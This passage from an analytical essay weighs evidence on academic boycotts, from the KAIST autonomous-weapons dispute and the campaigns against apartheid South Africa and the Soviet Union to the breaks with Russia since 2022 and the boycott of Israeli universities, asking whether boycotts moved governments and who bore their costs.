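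The promise also fitted South Korea's official position. At a UN meeting in 2015, its representatives said they were "wary of fully autonomous weapons systems that remove meaningful human control". Shin could therefore repeat the signatories' language without contradicting the government that runs the university. A demand to close the centre would probably have failed, because KAIST publicly committed to the partnership in the same week.

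KAIST had a strong international reputation to lose. Times Higher Education ranked it 95th in the world that year, and Walsh called it "the MIT of Korea". The signatories included some of the best-known people in AI, and they threatened to avoid the entire university over a centre with 25 of its researchers. The computer scientist Ronald Arkin found this "a bit extreme" (Crowder 2018, Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists). But because the threat covered the whole university, the centre became a problem for the president as well as for the people who worked there.

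It also helped that Walsh announced the boycott five days before the UN meeting, where delegates were going to discuss what "meaningful human control" meant. Walsh, quoted in New Atlas, explained the success by saying that the organisers had privately sought assurances more than a month earlier, but KAIST gave them publicly the day after the announcement.

The best evidence that the boycott caused the reply is that the private letters in March, which raised much the same concern with the same president, apparently got no answer. By April the critics had added famous names, press coverage and a threat to withdraw collaboration, and the UN meeting was closer. Because all of this changed together, we can't tell how much the threatened loss of collaboration mattered compared with the bad publicity. The boycott was over in five days, so the signatories never had to show that they would turn down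 visits and joint projects for months.

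## Did boycotts by scientists move the South African and Soviet governments?

Neither boycott seems to have moved its target government much on its own. The academic boycott of South Africa irritated scholars there for years, but most found ways round it, and there is little evidence that their irritation put pressure on the government. Soviet leaders did take notice when Western scientists cut ties over imprisoned colleagues, but the prisoners did not go free until 1986, when a new leader was also changing much else.

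Both campaigns were aimed at governments and went on for years, whereas the KAIST dispute was with a single university and lasted five days.

### Three decades of refusals over apartheid

Apartheid, which the National Party introduced after taking power in 1948, segregated South Africans by race and reserved power for the white minority. In the late 1950s new laws effectively barred Black students from white universities and created separate institutions for them, where the state controlled appointments. The boycotters wanted the government to abolish apartheid altogether. Lancaster and Haricombe describe the academic boycott as one part of a campaign of political, economic, cultural and sporting sanctions, which UN agencies and the African National Congress (ANC), the main liberation movement, supported.

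For most of that time, few academics abroad did much to boycott South Africa. The historian Dion Georgiou, in *Universities, Solidarity, and International Boycotts*, traces the academic boycott to the early 1960s, when the UN began calling for sanctions, and Black academics in South Africa, with a minority of their white colleagues, called for a boycott of the country's universities. Activity rose in the mid-1960s and then became intermittent. The UN called for a partial academic boycott in 1980, and the European Community and Commonwealth leaders passed similar resolutions in 1985, but the boycott gained real momentum only in the late 1980s, so any effects it had probably came mostly in its last few years.

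The refusal to supply books was especially controversial. The 1986 US trade sanctions exempted books and journals, but several large American publishers stopped supplying South Africa anyway, including University Microfilms International, which sold copies of dissertations. Denmark embargoed books and journals completely. A South African librarian said it had become easier to get material from the Soviet Union than from the United States. Some libraries abroad sent back South African requests with anti-apartheid slogans scribbled across them.

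### What the boycott did to South African academics

The best evidence on this comes from a survey that Lancaster and Haricombe carried out in 1990 and 1991. They posted questionnaires to a random sample of 900 academics at 21 South African universities, 300 each in the sciences, the social sciences and the humanities. They got 513 back and then interviewed 42 academics in person. They also surveyed 28 research libraries, and 23 replied.

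About 57% of the academics who replied had felt some effect of the boycott. The most common effects were that foreign scholars refused to visit (155 people reported this) and that books and other materials were hard to get (153). Foreign conferences had turned away 76 of them (15%), 48 (9%) had trouble collaborating with people abroad, and 31 (6%) said that foreign publishers had rejected their manuscripts. Academics who had suffered from the boycott may have been more likely to reply. But even if it had affected none of those who didn't reply, about a third of the whole sample would have felt it.

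Lancaster and Haricombe concluded from their survey that the academic boycott of South Africa was "more of an irritation than a true obstacle to scholarly progress". Scholars and libraries usually got what they needed through third parties in friendlier countries, though later and at greater expense. Reuben Musiker, librarian of the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg for 20 years, wrote in a review of the survey that British libraries went on filling South African requests throughout the boycott. The main exception was dissertations from University Microfilms. Musiker thought the economic boycott did libraries more damage, because it drove down the value of the rand and wrecked their budgets.

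Universities could also pay to replace lost international contacts. *Internationalisation at Stellenbosch University during the international academic boycott* (Baumert and Botha, 2016) found that the university kept up various international activities despite the boycott. Academics who had worked there remembered a time of isolation, but according to Georgiou's summary the records look more mixed. The share of foreign students was small but growing, although far fewer came from Western Europe after 1985. The university spent more on research trips abroad and on visiting academics to make up for the contacts it was losing.

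The survey's percentages probably understate the effects, because some academics stopped applying to foreign conferences or submitting to certain journals, and so had no rejections from them to report. Lancaster and Haricombe call this "self boycott". However, a few of the 31 reported rejections may have been ordinary ones, since an author whose paper was turned down by a foreign journal could not be sure whether politics was the reason. Some researchers even suspected that suppliers were deliberately sending them inactive biological materials.

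If the aim was to put pressure on the government, the boycott was also poorly targeted. Academics at English-language universities reported effects more often than those at Afrikaans universities, and academics at the mostly Black universities reported them least. Stellenbosch, an Afrikaans institution whose alumni included several apartheid-era prime ministers, had been insular before the boycott and had limited dealings even with the English-language universities. A boycott can only cut off foreign contacts that academics already have, and those at the universities closest to the government seem to have depended on such contacts less.

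### Should the boycott have spared opponents of apartheid?

Individual academics could not exempt themselves from a total boycott. Foreign colleagues would refuse to visit a professor in Cape Town whether the professor denounced the government or defended it, because only the government could meet the boycotters' demand.

Supporters of a selective boycott wanted to reward academics who opposed apartheid. The National Medical and Dental Association, an anti-apartheid body, switched to a policy of "selective support" in 1989. *Academic boycott* (Benatar, 1991) reports that the association still considered the boycott morally justified but thought selective support would now do more for political change, because it would give academics a reason to oppose apartheid more actively.

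Benatar, a physician at the University of Cape Town, agreed about the support but opposed combining it with a boycott of the rest, partly because boycotters would struggle to judge consistently who was opposing the regime actively enough. Yngve Nordkvelle, a Norwegian education scholar whom Georgiou discusses, argued that liberal academics in South Africa deserved no exemption because their opposition had done little to soften apartheid.

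But some of the people affected had done work that embarrassed the government. Martin Hall, a deputy vice-chancellor at Cape Town, pointed out that before the boycott of South African archaeologists began in 1985, archaeologists in the country had published radiocarbon dates showing that Black people had lived there for 1,000 years longer than the government claimed. It is hard to see how isolating those archaeologists could have helped to bring down apartheid, though Nordkvelle could reply that their dates did not bring it down either.

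### Did the boycott help to end apartheid?

The National Party entered talks with the ANC in 1987, released Nelson Mandela and other ANC leaders in 1990 and repealed the apartheid laws in 1991. The ANC won the first fully democratic elections in 1994. The academic boycott was strongest just as the government began to negotiate, so it may have helped end apartheid, but trade sanctions, unrest at home or the sporting boycott could explain the timing equally well. Georgiou thinks it may be impossible to measure with any precision how much the academic boycott contributed.

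The academic boycott could have put pressure on the South African government by harming the economy. South African universities had close links with industry and the state, and Georgiou finds it plausible that damage to research added to the economic strains that pushed the government to negotiate. A large effect is unlikely, though, because very few survey respondents in any field said that the boycott had seriously interfered with their work, even though scientists were more likely than other academics to call the effects severe.

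The academic boycott could also have changed how white South Africans saw their country. The literary scholar Derek Attridge, in *Ban the Boycott*, argues that it helped make them recognise that South Africa had become a pariah in every walk of life. Many of the academics in the survey did feel isolated, but they also felt that foreigners were discriminating against them unjustly, and people who feel that way don't necessarily blame their own government. Isolation also often led to quarrels among colleagues. Sport reached far more white South Africans than scholarship did, and Times Higher Education's *Mandela's death triggers memories of anti-apartheid struggle* (2013) suggests that the sporting boycott may have had the biggest impact on apartheid.

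Lancaster and Haricombe thought the academic boycott of South Africa was more a symbolic gesture than an effective agent of change. This is a reasonable judgement about its effect on scholarship, which they measured. But they didn't study how ministers made decisions, so they couldn't rule out that the boycott added slightly to the general pressure on the government.

Some boycotters may not have minded whether the boycott moved the South African government. The South African scholar Jonathan Hyslop recalled in a 2006 essay, excerpted as *A South African recalls the academic boycott* (2013), that many keen supporters he met abroad in the 1980s had no interest in the details of what was happening in South Africa. He thought the boycott often became a way for scholars to separate themselves from evil.

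### The pledge for Orlov and Shcharansky

The scientists who boycotted the Soviet Union wanted the release of two prisoners, a far smaller demand than the end of a political system. Yuri Orlov, a physicist, had founded a group in Moscow in 1976 to monitor whether the Soviet government kept the human rights promises it had made in the 1975 Helsinki accords. Anatoly Shcharansky (later Natan Sharansky), a computer specialist, was active in the group and campaigned for the right of Soviet Jews to emigrate. Soviet courts gave both men long sentences in 1978.

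Physicists in Berkeley, California, founded Scientists for Orlov and Shcharansky, which became known as SOS. By 1979 more than 2,400 American scientists had signed its pledge, including 13 Nobel laureates. The Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported that most of them would "withhold all personal cooperation with the Soviet Union" until both men were free. Others made a more limited pledge to stay away from international conferences in the Soviet Union and oppose any expansion of exchange programmes, though they might continue with existing ones.

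This was about as clear as a condition for ending a boycott could be. Anyone could tell whether the two men were free, and SOS promised to disband once they were.

Andrew Sessler (1995), one of the organisers, recalls in *Physicists and the Eternal Struggle for Human Rights* that the founders had misgivings because cutting contact went against scientific tradition. But they believed that the Soviet Union needed international cooperation to keep its science first-rate. Within weeks they received a smuggled letter praising the action, which Naum Meiman and Andrei Sakharov had written on behalf of many dissidents. Sakharov was a physicist who had helped to build the Soviet hydrogen bomb and had won the Nobel Peace Prize for defending human rights.

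Moscow radio and Pravda, the Communist Party newspaper, denounced the pledge. The Hoover Institution's *Scientists For Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky records*, a guide to the SOS archive, states that the Secretariat of the party's Central Committee commissioned the Pravda article. Mikhail Gorbachev, who would free Sakharov seven years later, was a member of the Secretariat. So top Soviet leaders had noticed the boycott, although at first it only angered them.

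Other Soviet scientists were less grateful than the dissidents. In Physics Today's *Human rights and international collaboration*, a former Soviet mathematician remembers reading American proposals to expel all Soviet members from the American Mathematical Society and stop sending them its publications. The proposals shocked many Soviet scientists, who were already losing some of their journals to theft by the KGB.

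Some American protests ended sooner than the pledge. A group of American condensed-matter physicists cancelled a symposium in the Soviet Union after Orlov's trial in 1978. By June 1979, according to Physics Today, the group was planning a three-to-four-week workshop in Soviet Armenia that autumn. Elihu Abrahams, one of its coordinators, said the physicists had been reacting to "a very dramatic moment" and had never meant to end relations indefinitely. Leo Kadanoff, another member, still disliked many Soviet policies but thought physicists had to weigh the benefits of protest against the value of scientific contact.

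Orlov was still in prison. The cancellation apparently had no condition attached, so it ended when the physicists felt ready to go back. A Soviet official who followed the episode might reasonably have concluded that the best response to Western anger was to wait.

### A worldwide boycott, alongside government sanctions

In January 1980 the Soviet authorities exiled Sakharov, the country's best-known dissident scientist, to the closed city of Gorky after he criticised the invasion of Afghanistan. The threat of lost cooperation had not deterred them, and it had not obviously improved conditions for the original two either. That month, members of the US Congress wrote that Orlov was reportedly in solitary confinement on a reduced diet.

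SOS added Sakharov's name to its own and extended the boycott to other countries. By Sessler's count, 7,900 scientists in 44 countries joined, while the Hoover Institution puts the number above 8,000. The historian Charles Rhéaume (1999), in *Science et droits de l'homme*, describes joining as a painful choice for many of them. Sakharov's exile made boycotts acceptable even to large scientific societies that had recently been reluctant to protest in public. Alston (2023), in *Scientists for Sakharov, Orlov and Shcharansky*, notes that SOS's leaders, unlike many scientific organisations of the time, embraced the political nature of their campaign.

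The Federation of American Scientists' *FAS Adopts Sakharov* set out a more limited pledge. Its signatories would refuse to take part in official exchanges until Sakharov was released, but could keep up personal contacts, send copies of their papers and attend meetings about war and peace. The federation wanted some scientists to go to the Soviet Union and complain while others refused, and did not think it needed unanimity.

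From this point, the effect of the scientists' boycott is very hard to separate from that of government action. By the end of January 1980, the White House had postponed three high-level scientific meetings and withheld a piece of equipment meant for a joint project, and the US National Academy of Sciences had deferred its joint seminars. The government had also restricted exports of wheat and technical equipment, and the United States boycotted that summer's Olympics in Moscow.

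The scientists were influencing Soviet officials partly through American politicians. The U.S. Congress's *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980) includes a letter in which members of Congress told the Soviet Union's chief prosecutor that American scientists had broken off contact "at considerable professional sacrifice". Two congressmen also proposed a one-year halt to official and non-essential visits by Soviet scientists.

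Thousands of scientists may well have kept their pledges, but a good deal of cooperation continued. The historian Anna Doel (2025) reports in *The successes and challenges of US–Soviet scientific communication* that the official exchange programme survived these years and that many American participants remember the 1980s as a golden age of joint work. In 1980, the State Department unofficially offered a way to withdraw to some American climate researchers who had already accepted an invitation to a symposium in Siberia, but four of them went anyway.

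### What freed the three scientists?

The Soviet government released all three men in 1986. Shcharansky left in a prisoner exchange on 11 February (Sessler says January). Orlov flew to New York in October (Sessler says September) as part of a deal that also freed Nicholas Daniloff, an American journalist, and Gennadi Zakharov, an accused Soviet spy. Mervis reports in *Sakharov Release May Bolster Ties with West, Say Activists* that Gorbachev decided on 16 December to let Sakharov return to Moscow. SOS then disbanded, as it had promised.

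Historians differ on how much credit the scientists deserve. Rhéaume concludes that their protests played a crucial role in Sakharov's release, because the Soviet regime valued Western science as a source of military and industrial strength. Rubinson (2024), in *What Would Sakharov Say?*, describes the release as part of Gorbachev's reforms and argues that Sakharov was so popular in the United States that scientists there risked little, if anything, by supporting him. This low risk is hard to reconcile with the "sacrifice" in the letter from Congress, though a researcher with a long-standing Soviet collaboration would have given up more than one who had never planned to visit.

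The Hoover Institution says the scientists "contributed significantly" to the three releases. In its guide to the archive, it credits the US government, SOS and others. But Morris Pripstein, the chairman of SOS, donated the papers and helped to revise the guide, so the assessment is not fully independent.

The timing suggests that the change of leader mattered most. The boycott for Orlov and Shcharansky had been running for about six years when Gorbachev came to power in March 1985, and both men were still captive. All three scientists were free by the end of 1986. There is no sign that the boycott suddenly became stronger in between. Sessler told Mervis at the time that "the Soviets are moving to solve some of these problems themselves", a more modest claim than saying the boycott had forced them to.

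The releases of Orlov and Shcharansky also came through bargains between governments. Soviet officials got other people back in exchange, which scientists could not have offered them. If the officials had been desperate to restore scientific contact, they could have released the two men years earlier for that alone.

The boycott may have affected which dissidents the Soviet Union freed first more than whether it freed any, and this smaller claim is easier to defend. The organisers wanted to make the prisoners' names household words. Famous prisoners were the obvious choices when American officials were deciding whose release to request, or when Gorbachev wanted a release that the West would notice. Soviet records of how officials chose the three men could test this idea, particularly if they mention the loss of scientific exchanges.

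An earlier campaign raises doubts about how much refusing to cooperate added to the effect of publicity. *Internationalized science and human rights activism during the late Cold War* (Popa, 2021) describes a committee of mathematicians that formed in January 1974 to help two Soviet colleagues whom the authorities had confined in psychiatric hospitals. The committee relied mainly on publicity, through petitions, telegrams and press conferences. The Soviet government released Yury Shikhanovich that July and Leonid Plyushch in 1976. The mathematicians also campaigned for Shcharansky, and SOS added a large boycott, but he spent nine years in captivity. His case was harder, because a court had convicted him of treason and espionage. Still, publicity seems to have been enough in the first two cases, and adding a boycott did not free Shcharansky quickly.

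The boycott could have improved prisoners' treatment in ways that release dates don't show. In *The Responsibility of Scientists* (1981), Sakharov hoped that organised action on behalf of the victims of repression would "ease their lot". Prison officials may treat a famous prisoner more carefully. The report of Orlov's solitary confinement is evidence against this, but it dates from early in the boycott, and nobody can know how the authorities would have treated him if foreign scientists had stayed silent.

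### How much do governments listen to their scientists?

A government might respond to an academic boycott because its scientists complain, or because it wants the knowledge that foreign contact brings. The South African boycott created little pressure of either kind, because most academics could still do their work without much difficulty. Satisfying the boycotters would also have meant giving up white rule, and even a cabinet that cared deeply about its universities would not have done that for easier access to conferences.

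The Soviet government wanted Western science more than the South African government did, and the boycotters asked less of it. People who knew the Soviet system disagreed about whether its scientists had any political influence. An anonymous Soviet physicist told Physics Today in 1979 that Americans should not underestimate the "scientific oligarchy". Edward Lozansky, a physicist who had emigrated, added that the government hand-picked the scientists it sent abroad and that they had more influence than their hosts supposed. David Apirion, an American microbiologist, went on an exchange visit in 1980 and spent a night in jail for openly visiting people who had been refused permission to emigrate. But as Doel recounts, Apirion thought that members of the Soviet Academy of Sciences had high salaries and chauffeurs while political officials had the power.

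If Apirion was right, Soviet academicians had a lot to lose from confronting their government and little chance of persuading it. Pressure on them may have worked better within their own academy, where they had some say. In September 1973, during an official campaign against Sakharov, US National Academy of Sciences president Philip Handler warned in a telegram that harassing or detaining Sakharov would have "severe effects" on relations between American and Soviet scientists. The Soviet academy did not expel Sakharov, and the Federation of American Scientists reports that Handler's telegram got the credit.

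Time reported that Western heads of government and foreign ministers also protested in the same weeks, and that their statements threatened Soviet hopes of economic cooperation. But on the question of Sakharov's membership, Handler was addressing an institution that valued its links with American scientists and could meet his demand just by leaving a colleague on its rolls.

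## Who bears the cost when researchers are cut off?

Most of the harm falls on researchers who did not make the disputed decision and cannot reverse it. Such researchers were harmed when scientists and institutions cut ties with Germany and its allies after the First World War, with Russia after 2022 and with Israel after 2023. All three boycotts accompanied wars that would have damaged research anyway, so it is hard to say how much harm the boycotts did by themselves. There is also little evidence that the most harmful boycotts had the most influence.

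### After the First World War

The most careful measurements of how isolation affects research concern the First World War and its aftermath. In 1914, scientists in the Allied countries, such as Britain and France, lost contact with colleagues in the Central Powers (Germany, Austria-Hungary, the Ottoman Empire and Bulgaria). Foreign journals arrived late, and organisers cancelled international conferences or held them for one side only. After the war, Allied scientists boycotted Central Powers scientists to punish them for their part in the war effort.

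In *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production* (2018), Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger studied how losing foreign research affected scientists' own work. They compared scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from abroad with scientists in fields that had relied on the best research from home. In the United States, for example, biochemists had depended on foreign work and biologists on American work. Because both groups lived through the war in the same country, a larger fall in the biochemists' output would more likely reflect lost access to foreign research than general disruption. To make such comparisons worldwide, the economists compiled lists of university scientists for 1900 and 1914 and collected the papers that 160 top journals published between 1900 and 1930.

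After 1914, the share of citations going to recent research from the other side fell by 22 percentage points, or about 85%. Citations to the other side's prewar papers held up much better, so scientists probably left out the newer papers because they hadn't seen them, not because they refused to cite them. American biochemists published about 30% fewer papers a year relative to American biologists. Scientists who had relied on the other side's research also produced less Nobel-nominated work and introduced fewer new scientific terms that later appeared in patents.

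Scientists' productivity fell mainly because they lost access to the very best foreign research. It fell twice as much among scientists who had relied on the top 1% of research as among those who had relied on the top 3%. In absolute terms, output also fell 5 to 15 times more for scientists with above-median productivity than for those below the median.

Iaria and colleagues tried to rule out other effects of the war. They allowed for anything that affected a whole camp, a whole field or one field within one camp in a particular year. They also checked more than 6,500 obituaries for unusual death rates and repeated the analysis without chemists, who were the most heavily involved in developing weapons. The decline still appeared after these checks, which makes it likely that lost access caused it. But the war and the boycott both cut off access, and the main estimates cover the whole period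 from 1914, so the 30% decline shouldn't be attributed to the boycott alone.

The American biochemists were on the side that imposed the boycott, so it probably harmed the boycotters' own colleagues too. A boycott today would cut off less knowledge, because scientists no longer wait for journals to arrive by ship, but it can still take away money, equipment and co-authors.

### Russia since 2022

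Institutions and governments led the break with Russia, so it looked more like sanctions than a boycott by individual researchers. Within ten days of the full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the European Commission suspended payments to 29 Russian research projects, worth €12.6 million, according to Investigate Europe's *Revealed* (2026). Germany's main science organisations recommended freezing all cooperation with Russian state institutions. According to *Beyond a Year of Sanctions in Science* (Albrecht, Ali and colleagues, 2023), DESY, a physics laboratory in Hamburg, went further and banned joint publications and joint participation in conferences.

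The teams running experiments at CERN, the particle physics centre near Geneva, took longer to decide. They held back their publications for about a year and voted in secret many times. In February 2023 they agreed to keep Russian and Belarusian authors on their papers but replace the names of those authors' institutes with a neutral phrase.

Natasa Raicevic, a physicist at the University of Montenegro, remembers CERN treating Serbia and Montenegro more harshly in the 1990s than it later treated Russia. CERN shut down computer links and stopped all cooperation. The United Nations had imposed an embargo then, but it did not impose one on Russia in 2022. But Raicevic also points out that Russians contributed much more to CERN's work than Yugoslavs had. If that helped protect them, the researchers whom boycotters need least are likely to suffer the most.

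In the largest count of researchers affected in Russia and Ukraine, Ding (2026, *Frontlines and faultlines*) tracked scholars' publications and affiliations from 2000 to 2023. Between 2021 and 2023, the number of scholars who had stayed in Russia and were publishing from there fell by more than 60,000, and the number in Ukraine fell by 13,000. In 2023, more than 5,500 scholars left Russia for good and published abroad, as did more than 1,600 from Ukraine. Russia's collaborations with the West shrank, while those with neighbouring countries grew.

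Ukraine offers a rough comparison, because it went through the same war without sanctions and many countries offered its scholars help. Measured against everyone in the data, the declines are similar, roughly 7% for Russia and 6% for Ukraine. So a war can do this much damage without a boycott, though the causes may differ because Ukraine was under attack and most of Russia was not. Both figures probably overstate the damage, because Ding counted only people who had published before 2014, so no young researchers could replace those who retired. Departures from both countries had also already started rising around 2020.

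Scholars who stayed in Russia published less in nuclear physics, plasma physics and parts of materials science, and more on subjects such as food security. Ding blames the decline on sanctions, which made equipment, reagents and software harder to get, and thinks the Russian government moved money towards its strategic priorities. Sanctions can't be the whole explanation, since scholars who stayed in Ukraine also published less on nuclear structure. But if Ding is right, isolation pushed Russian researchers towards the work their government wanted.

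Physicists who had worked with Russians were among the strongest critics of the break. Some at DESY and CERN formed the Science4Peace Forum, which argued in a petition that the measures put no pressure on the Russian government and often hurt colleagues who had taken risks to condemn the war. Alexander Glazov, a physicist at DESY, wrote that most Russian and Belarusian scientists strongly opposed the war and that isolating them might push them towards supporting it. Glazov cited no survey for this, and an honest one would be hard to do in wartime Russia. Götz Neuneck, of the Federation of German Scientists, was more sympathetic to the freeze because the institutions it covered openly supported the invasion. Neuneck still wanted governments to keep estimating the collateral damage and to reverse the measures quickly once conditions allowed.

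Ukrainian critics objected to the compromises. Glazov reports that Ukraine boycotted, or threatened to boycott, events that let Russians take part, and calls this understandable. Ukrainians took the same position when they asked publishers to remove Russian scientists from editorial boards. Ding cites estimates that Ukraine's research spending fell by 38.5% by 2022 and that the war displaced about 12% of its scholars. Omitting an institute's name from a Russian physicist's paper is minor compared with these losses, but the losses don't show that restrictions on Russian scientists helped Ukrainians.

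### What the boycott of Israeli universities demands

The academic boycott of Israel began long before the war in Gaza. The Palestinian Campaign for the Academic and Cultural Boycott of Israel (PACBI) called for it in 2004, and the boycott is now part of the wider Boycott, Divestment and Sanctions (BDS) movement. The movement accuses Israeli universities of developing weapons and military doctrines, justifying the occupation of Palestinian land and discriminating against non-Jewish students. For example, it says the Technion, a technical university in Haifa, developed remote-controlled bulldozers that demolish Palestinian homes.

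The boycott is meant to continue until Israeli academic institutions recognise Palestinian rights as the movement defines them and end all complicity in violations of international law. Unlike the laboratories targeted by the 2002 letter, universities could do some of this themselves, for example by closing a weapons project. But "all forms of complicity" has no obvious limit, and a university president might reasonably doubt that any concession would be enough.

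PACBI's guidelines target institutions and reject boycotts of people for their nationality, their opinions or working at an Israeli university. The boycott does apply to a rector or dean who represents the university, and the movement says its rules do not protect anyone from a separate "common sense" boycott for personally taking part in or advocating serious abuses.

VERA, the association of Israel's university heads, says that excluding partners for their national origin violates academic freedom and European rules against discrimination. Its chairman, Ben-Gurion University president Daniel Chamovitz, denies that academic boycotts put pressure on governments. "They isolate scientists," he wrote in a post quoted in The Algemeiner's *Academic BDS Gains Ground in Europe, Poses Strategic Threat to Israel*. The Academic Engagement Network, an American group that campaigns against such boycotts,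 says the claim that a boycott can target a university without targeting its scholars is "untenable" (AEN (2024)).

### How much damage has it done?

Israel's role in European research has shrunk since the war began in October 2023. Israeli partners were in 2.5% of the projects signed in 2025 under Horizon Europe, the EU's main research programme, down from 5.4% in 2022, according to Science|Business' *Israeli participation in Horizon Europe halved between 2021 and 2025* (2026). Many of these projects bring together teams from several countries, so foreign researchers can keep Israelis out by not inviting them.

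Boycotts are only one possible cause of the fall. The army called up many Israeli researchers, the war interrupted flights, and competition increased when Britain and Switzerland rejoined the programme in 2024 and 2025. David Harel, president of the Israel Academy of Sciences and Humanities, thought the fall was "probably a combination" of disruption, competition and boycotts. Some partners may also have kept away out of caution. A speaker quoted in Globes' *Calls to exclude Israel from Horizon jeopardize research* described European researchers wondering whether to include an Israeli when nobody knew if Israel would stay in the programme.

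The fall in funding looks even steeper, from €303 million in 2022 to €119 million, partly because funding in 2022 was unusually high. Cursor's *Israel receives less European research funding* explains that delays pushed some of the 2021 money into 2022, so the Netherlands also received almost twice as much that year as it did later. Israel's funding still fell further than the Netherlands'.

Calcalist's *Israel's academic isolation is becoming harder to ignore* (2026) reports that Israelis won around 30 European Research Council grants for early-career researchers each year until 2024, but 10 in 2025 and 11 in 2026. The Hebrew University of Jerusalem won 10 in 2023 and none in 2026.

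A boycott is a less direct explanation here, because these grants go to individual researchers, who can apply without a foreign partner. It could still hurt applicants who had already lost collaborations or whose reviewers were prejudiced against them. Calcalist lists other possible causes, including Switzerland's return, slightly fewer Israeli applications and a new procedure that gives more weight to interviews and less to CVs, but doubts that they are enough to explain such a large fall. Israel's Council for Higher Education also blames the cumulative effect of years of war.

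VERA's task force recorded 300 boycott incidents in the year after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023 and 700 in the following year, Stub reports in *'A very bad year'*. Of the roughly 1,000 incidents recorded by November 2025, 57% involved excluding individual researchers, according to Israel Today's *Academic boycott of Israel intensifies in Europe*, and 22% were boycotts between institutions, according to TRT World. TRT World also misreports the 1,000 incidents as 1,000 European universities with full boycotts. The head of the task force, Emmanuel Nahshon, said that just over 30 European universities had voted for an institutional boycott.

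VERA is a party to the dispute, since it represents the universities that the boycott targets. Its figures depend on what researchers choose to report, and they include more than refusals to collaborate. In the next report, 41% of cases involved an explicit suspension of cooperation and 29% involved the physical disruption of lectures or conferences (Ynet, 2026). The count may also miss many cases. Nahshon told Stub about journals that never answered Israeli authors and conferences that didn't invite Israeli experts, and in such cases nobody can prove a boycott. The 57% also doesn't measure how many people each kind of boycott affects, since a university that suspends all its Israeli agreements can affect dozens of researchers in a single incident.

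Golany, Carmi and colleagues (2026) at the Samuel Neaman Institute, a policy institute at the Technion, reached a calmer conclusion from data on research itself. In *The Academic Boycott of Israel*, they found "relative stability" in Israel's ERC grants, publications and international collaborations, which followed trends similar to those of comparable countries and showed no evidence of significant damage. The institute also runs a programme to help universities fight boycotts, so it had no obvious reason to play down the harm.

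Some of its figures are less reassuring. Israel's annual publications grew by 5% between 2020 and 2025, half the average growth in Belgium, Denmark and Sweden. The share of Israeli papers with foreign co-authors fell in 2025 while it kept rising in those countries. The finding on ERC grants is hard to reconcile with Calcalist's numbers, which add up to 59 grants across the three career stages in 2024 and 30 in 2025. Golany and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the return of Britain and Switzerland, and note that other countries' grants fell too.

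Hundreds of researchers can lose invitations and projects while a country's total output hardly changes, especially since papers published in 2025 often come from collaborations that began years earlier. The boycott has clearly hurt individuals and has probably contributed to the fall in Horizon projects, though how much is unknown. Its effect on Israel's overall research output seems small so far.

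### Why boycotts of institutions reach individuals

Researchers lose something whenever a university breaks off a joint project, and sometimes they are at the university that withdraws. In March 2026, Ghent University in Belgium announced that it had left Osteonet, a project to model bone tissue in 3D, because Tel Aviv University was taking part. Ghent objected to its Israeli partners' links with the state, the army and the security services, which had little to do with the bone research. Maggiore, Maltepioti and colleagues (2026), in *Revealed*, report that Ghent could give up its place only after it found another partner to take over its role. Ghent estimated that leaving such projects unilaterally could cost it tens of millions of euros. María José Lera, a Spanish academic in a pro-Palestinian university network, said that in such cases the project goes ahead and "we are the ones who lose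 out".

Some refusals affect individuals because universities need outsiders to assess their staff and students. Under PACBI's guidelines, quoted in Opinio Juris' *Academic BDS and Individual Israeli Scholars* (2015), academics abroad should not serve on thesis, hiring or promotion committees for Israeli universities. They may review someone's work on a personal basis if the university does not use their names. This exception does little to help a doctoral student whose university needs a named examiner, or a lecturer whose promotion depends on a formal reference. A critic in Fathom objects that the guidelines also discourage academics from writing recommendations for students who want to study in Israel, which directly harms students who may not yet have any connection with an Israeli university.

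Other boycotters go further than the guidelines. In February 2024 a conference in Norway withdrew its invitation to Gilad Hirschberger, an Israeli psychologist, to give a keynote address. The organisers said they wanted to avoid working with representatives of "countries involved in ongoing warfare", which makes nationality the test. This happens because it is easier to find out which country a speaker comes from than whether the speaker's university develops weapons.

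A conference at Stellenbosch University in South Africa had faced a similar dispute in 2018. Several Israeli scholars were due to speak about whether people can empathise with their enemies' accounts of a conflict. After South African activists protested, the conference replaced their session with one on why the boycott of Israel mattered. Africa Is a Country's *Is the academic boycott of Israel a violation of academic freedom?* describes the activists' view that human rights should take priority over academic freedom. The conference chair, Pumla Gobodo-Madikizela, supported the right to boycott but did not think this conference was the place for it.

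Organisers have sometimes tried to separate people from their institutions by removing the institution's name. In 2025 the European Association of Archaeologists told 23 Israeli academics that they could attend its annual meeting only if they hid their affiliations. Guy Stiebel, one of the 23, considered this a boycott, and the association reversed the rule a day before the meeting. Belle II, a physics experiment in Japan, handled its disagreement over Russia more fairly. It identified every author by a researcher number instead of an institute, so no nationality stood out. The International Union of Pure and Applied Physics let scientists attend conferences under the union's name, but only if they did not actively support war, which brings back a political test.

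VERA's recent data suggest that the boycott may be moving closer to its stated aim. Ynet reports that most of the latest incidents targeted institutions and professional associations, while individuals had been the main targets in 2024 and 2025. In VERA's *The Academic Boycott* (2026), the share of reports connected with Horizon Europe rose from about 10% to nearly 25% in six months. A shift toward institutions will not necessarily spare individual researchers, because Horizon projects pay for their research.

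### Does a boycott violate academic freedom?

In 2005, a British lecturers' union voted to boycott two Israeli universities, Bar-Ilan and Haifa, but dropped the plan within a month. The AAUP condemned the plan and set out its objections more fully the following year. It argued that a boycott restricts the exchange of ideas and shuts out teachers and researchers who may have nothing to do with the disputed policy. Where a government already restricts academics, cutting off their foreign contacts can isolate them further. A boycott may also silence people who could have helped to change the policy.

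The association still accepted that academics could refuse to work with colleagues or institutions they disagreed with, and opposed such refusals only when they became a systematic boycott. In AAUP's *State of the Profession* (2024), Rana Jaleel and Risa Lieberwitz call this distinction incoherent, because a systematic boycott also consists of academics choosing not to cooperate. They add that administrators had used the old policy to dismiss democratic votes by staff and students.

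Under the 2024 statement that replaced it, each academic may choose whether to join a boycott, and universities and governments should not punish anyone for joining, refusing to join or criticising one. Jaleel and Lieberwitz argue that nobody has an unlimited right to a recommendation letter, conference funding or a particular study-abroad programme, so losing one is not necessarily a violation of academic freedom. PACBI similarly says that Israeli academics may lose "privileges, not rights".

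This is convincing for a single refusal, because no professor is entitled to a particular co-author and forcing someone to collaborate would restrict that person's freedom too. It is less convincing when refusals accumulate. A researcher whom most of a field avoids can still write anything, but may struggle to get a grant, a referee or an audience. Boycotters cannot easily dismiss this as unlikely, because their campaign gains force as more people join.

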